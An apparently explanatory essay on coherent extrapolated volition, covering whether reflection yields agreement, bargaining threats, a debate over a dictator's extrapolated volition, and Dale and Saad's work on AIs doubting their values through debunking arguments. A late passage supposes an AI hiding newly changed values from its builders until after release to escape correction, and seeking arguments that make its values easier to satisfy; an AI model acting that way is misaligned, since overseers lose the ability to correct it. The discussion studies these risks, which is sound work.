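Reflection might produce very little agreement, or agreement that includes many humans, aliens and AIs. Forethought finds either outcome more plausible than the common view that humans would agree with one another while AIs and aliens would reach different views. Shared human preferences seem too vague to lead all humans to precisely the same ideal. If something else did, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, it might influence other minds as well. That is the most hopeful idea here for someone who expects an AI to discover morality, though the agreement would still not include every possible mind.

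These conclusions depend on a demanding standard, that a future should achieve most of the value available. Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures would meet it, so even a small disagreement could lose most of that value. CEV could still do a great deal of good if people agreed only that nobody should starve or be turned into paperclips by an AI.

People who disagree might also trade. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar utopia and a few wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. But bargaining rewards threats too. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torment animals unless he gives her what she wants.

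### Extrapolating one person

The essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that if an AI followed one person's extrapolated volition, the choice of person would matter less than people fear. The argument doesn't rely on moral realism, and the essay grants that most animals and AIs would end up with values very unlike ours. But it argues that even most people we call evil have friends, a sense of beauty and a wish for others to flourish. Dictators do many of their worst deeds to stay in power, and they would have no need to once their power was secure. The essay claims more than 90% confidence in the case of Putin.

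Several readers were unconvinced. One thought that some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and that religious or political fanatics might want their enemies to exist and suffer. The same reader imagined a selfish ruler who leaves most of the cosmos unused and keeps a small court living and dying at his whim. Even if this ruler is no crueller than most, the world might contain as much terror as happiness. Another reader replied that a sadist may want only the feeling of power, and could get it without victims, but this reader would not want the world's fate to depend on that.

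The disagreement was still going in May 2026, when a post titled *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* appeared. Althaus also warns in *David Althaus's Shortform* that solving the technical problem of giving an AI the intended goals won't necessarily lead to a good future. He worries most about malevolent traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, and about fanatical ideologies.

Nobody can run the procedure on a dictator, so both sides have to guess what would survive reflection. Whichever side is right, a builder gains by including many people. If a few of them keep a cruel wish after reflection, the others will oppose it, provided the method of combining wants doesn't reward threats.

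### An AI that doubts where its values came from

An AI with good values might lose them through argument. Dale and Saad consider what would happen if it accepted an evolutionary debunking argument, such as Street's, which uses the origin of our values to cast doubt on them. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

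A paperclip maximizer would disregard an argument that it wants paperclips because of an accident in its training, since knowing this would not help it make more of them. The argument gives an AI reason to doubt its values if it treats them as beliefs about what is good, so it might also affect an AI designed to do what is morally right. An AI following CEV could be affected too, because people might change their values after considering the same argument.

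On the apple analogy, evolution may explain why we follow one moral procedure rather than another without showing that we get its results wrong. Dale and Saad point out that a belief's origin can still count against it. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief if she learned how it evolved. If what is right depends on what she would think after reflection, then evidence about the belief's origin is evidence against it.

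Some changes of this kind might be improvements. An AI could learn that humans favour their own species because of tribal instincts, and give more weight to animals. But it might apply the same reasoning to love for friends and family, which may have a similar origin, and discard that as well. Its builders could try to teach it which debunking arguments to accept, but philosophers disagree about that, so there is no agreed set of examples to train it on.

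Keeping the arguments away from the AI probably wouldn't work either. A capable system could reconstruct them from what it knew about biology and evidence. If it noticed that someone had removed them, it might infer that the arguments were good enough to worry its builders. An AI that first encountered the arguments after its release might also change in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed.

The AI could apply the argument to its own training. It would know that humans chose its values, and that humans evolved and often influence others by means that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare the AI to a child raised in a strict religion who keeps her doubts to herself until she leaves home. An AI that expected its builders to correct its new values might likewise hide them until after its release. It might even look for debunking arguments that would lead it to replace its values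 with ones that were easier to satisfy.

Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, as long as people can correct it later. A missed improvement can be made later, but if a powerful AI wrongly abandons its concern for human life, there may be nobody left to correct it. They propose giving decisions to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which can act only when its members largely agree.

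They suggest a simple test in which researchers give three copies of GPT-4 the outlooks of a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. The researchers would show the copies made-up evidence that the human belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to any moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. One vote against would save the person.

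If each copy had a 5% chance of voting to kill, and the votes were independent, all three would vote to kill about once in 8,000 trials. But the three copies learned from the same text, and giving them different instructions may not make them reason very differently. An argument that persuades one could easily persuade the others, so the chance of a unanimous vote to kill could be close to 5%.
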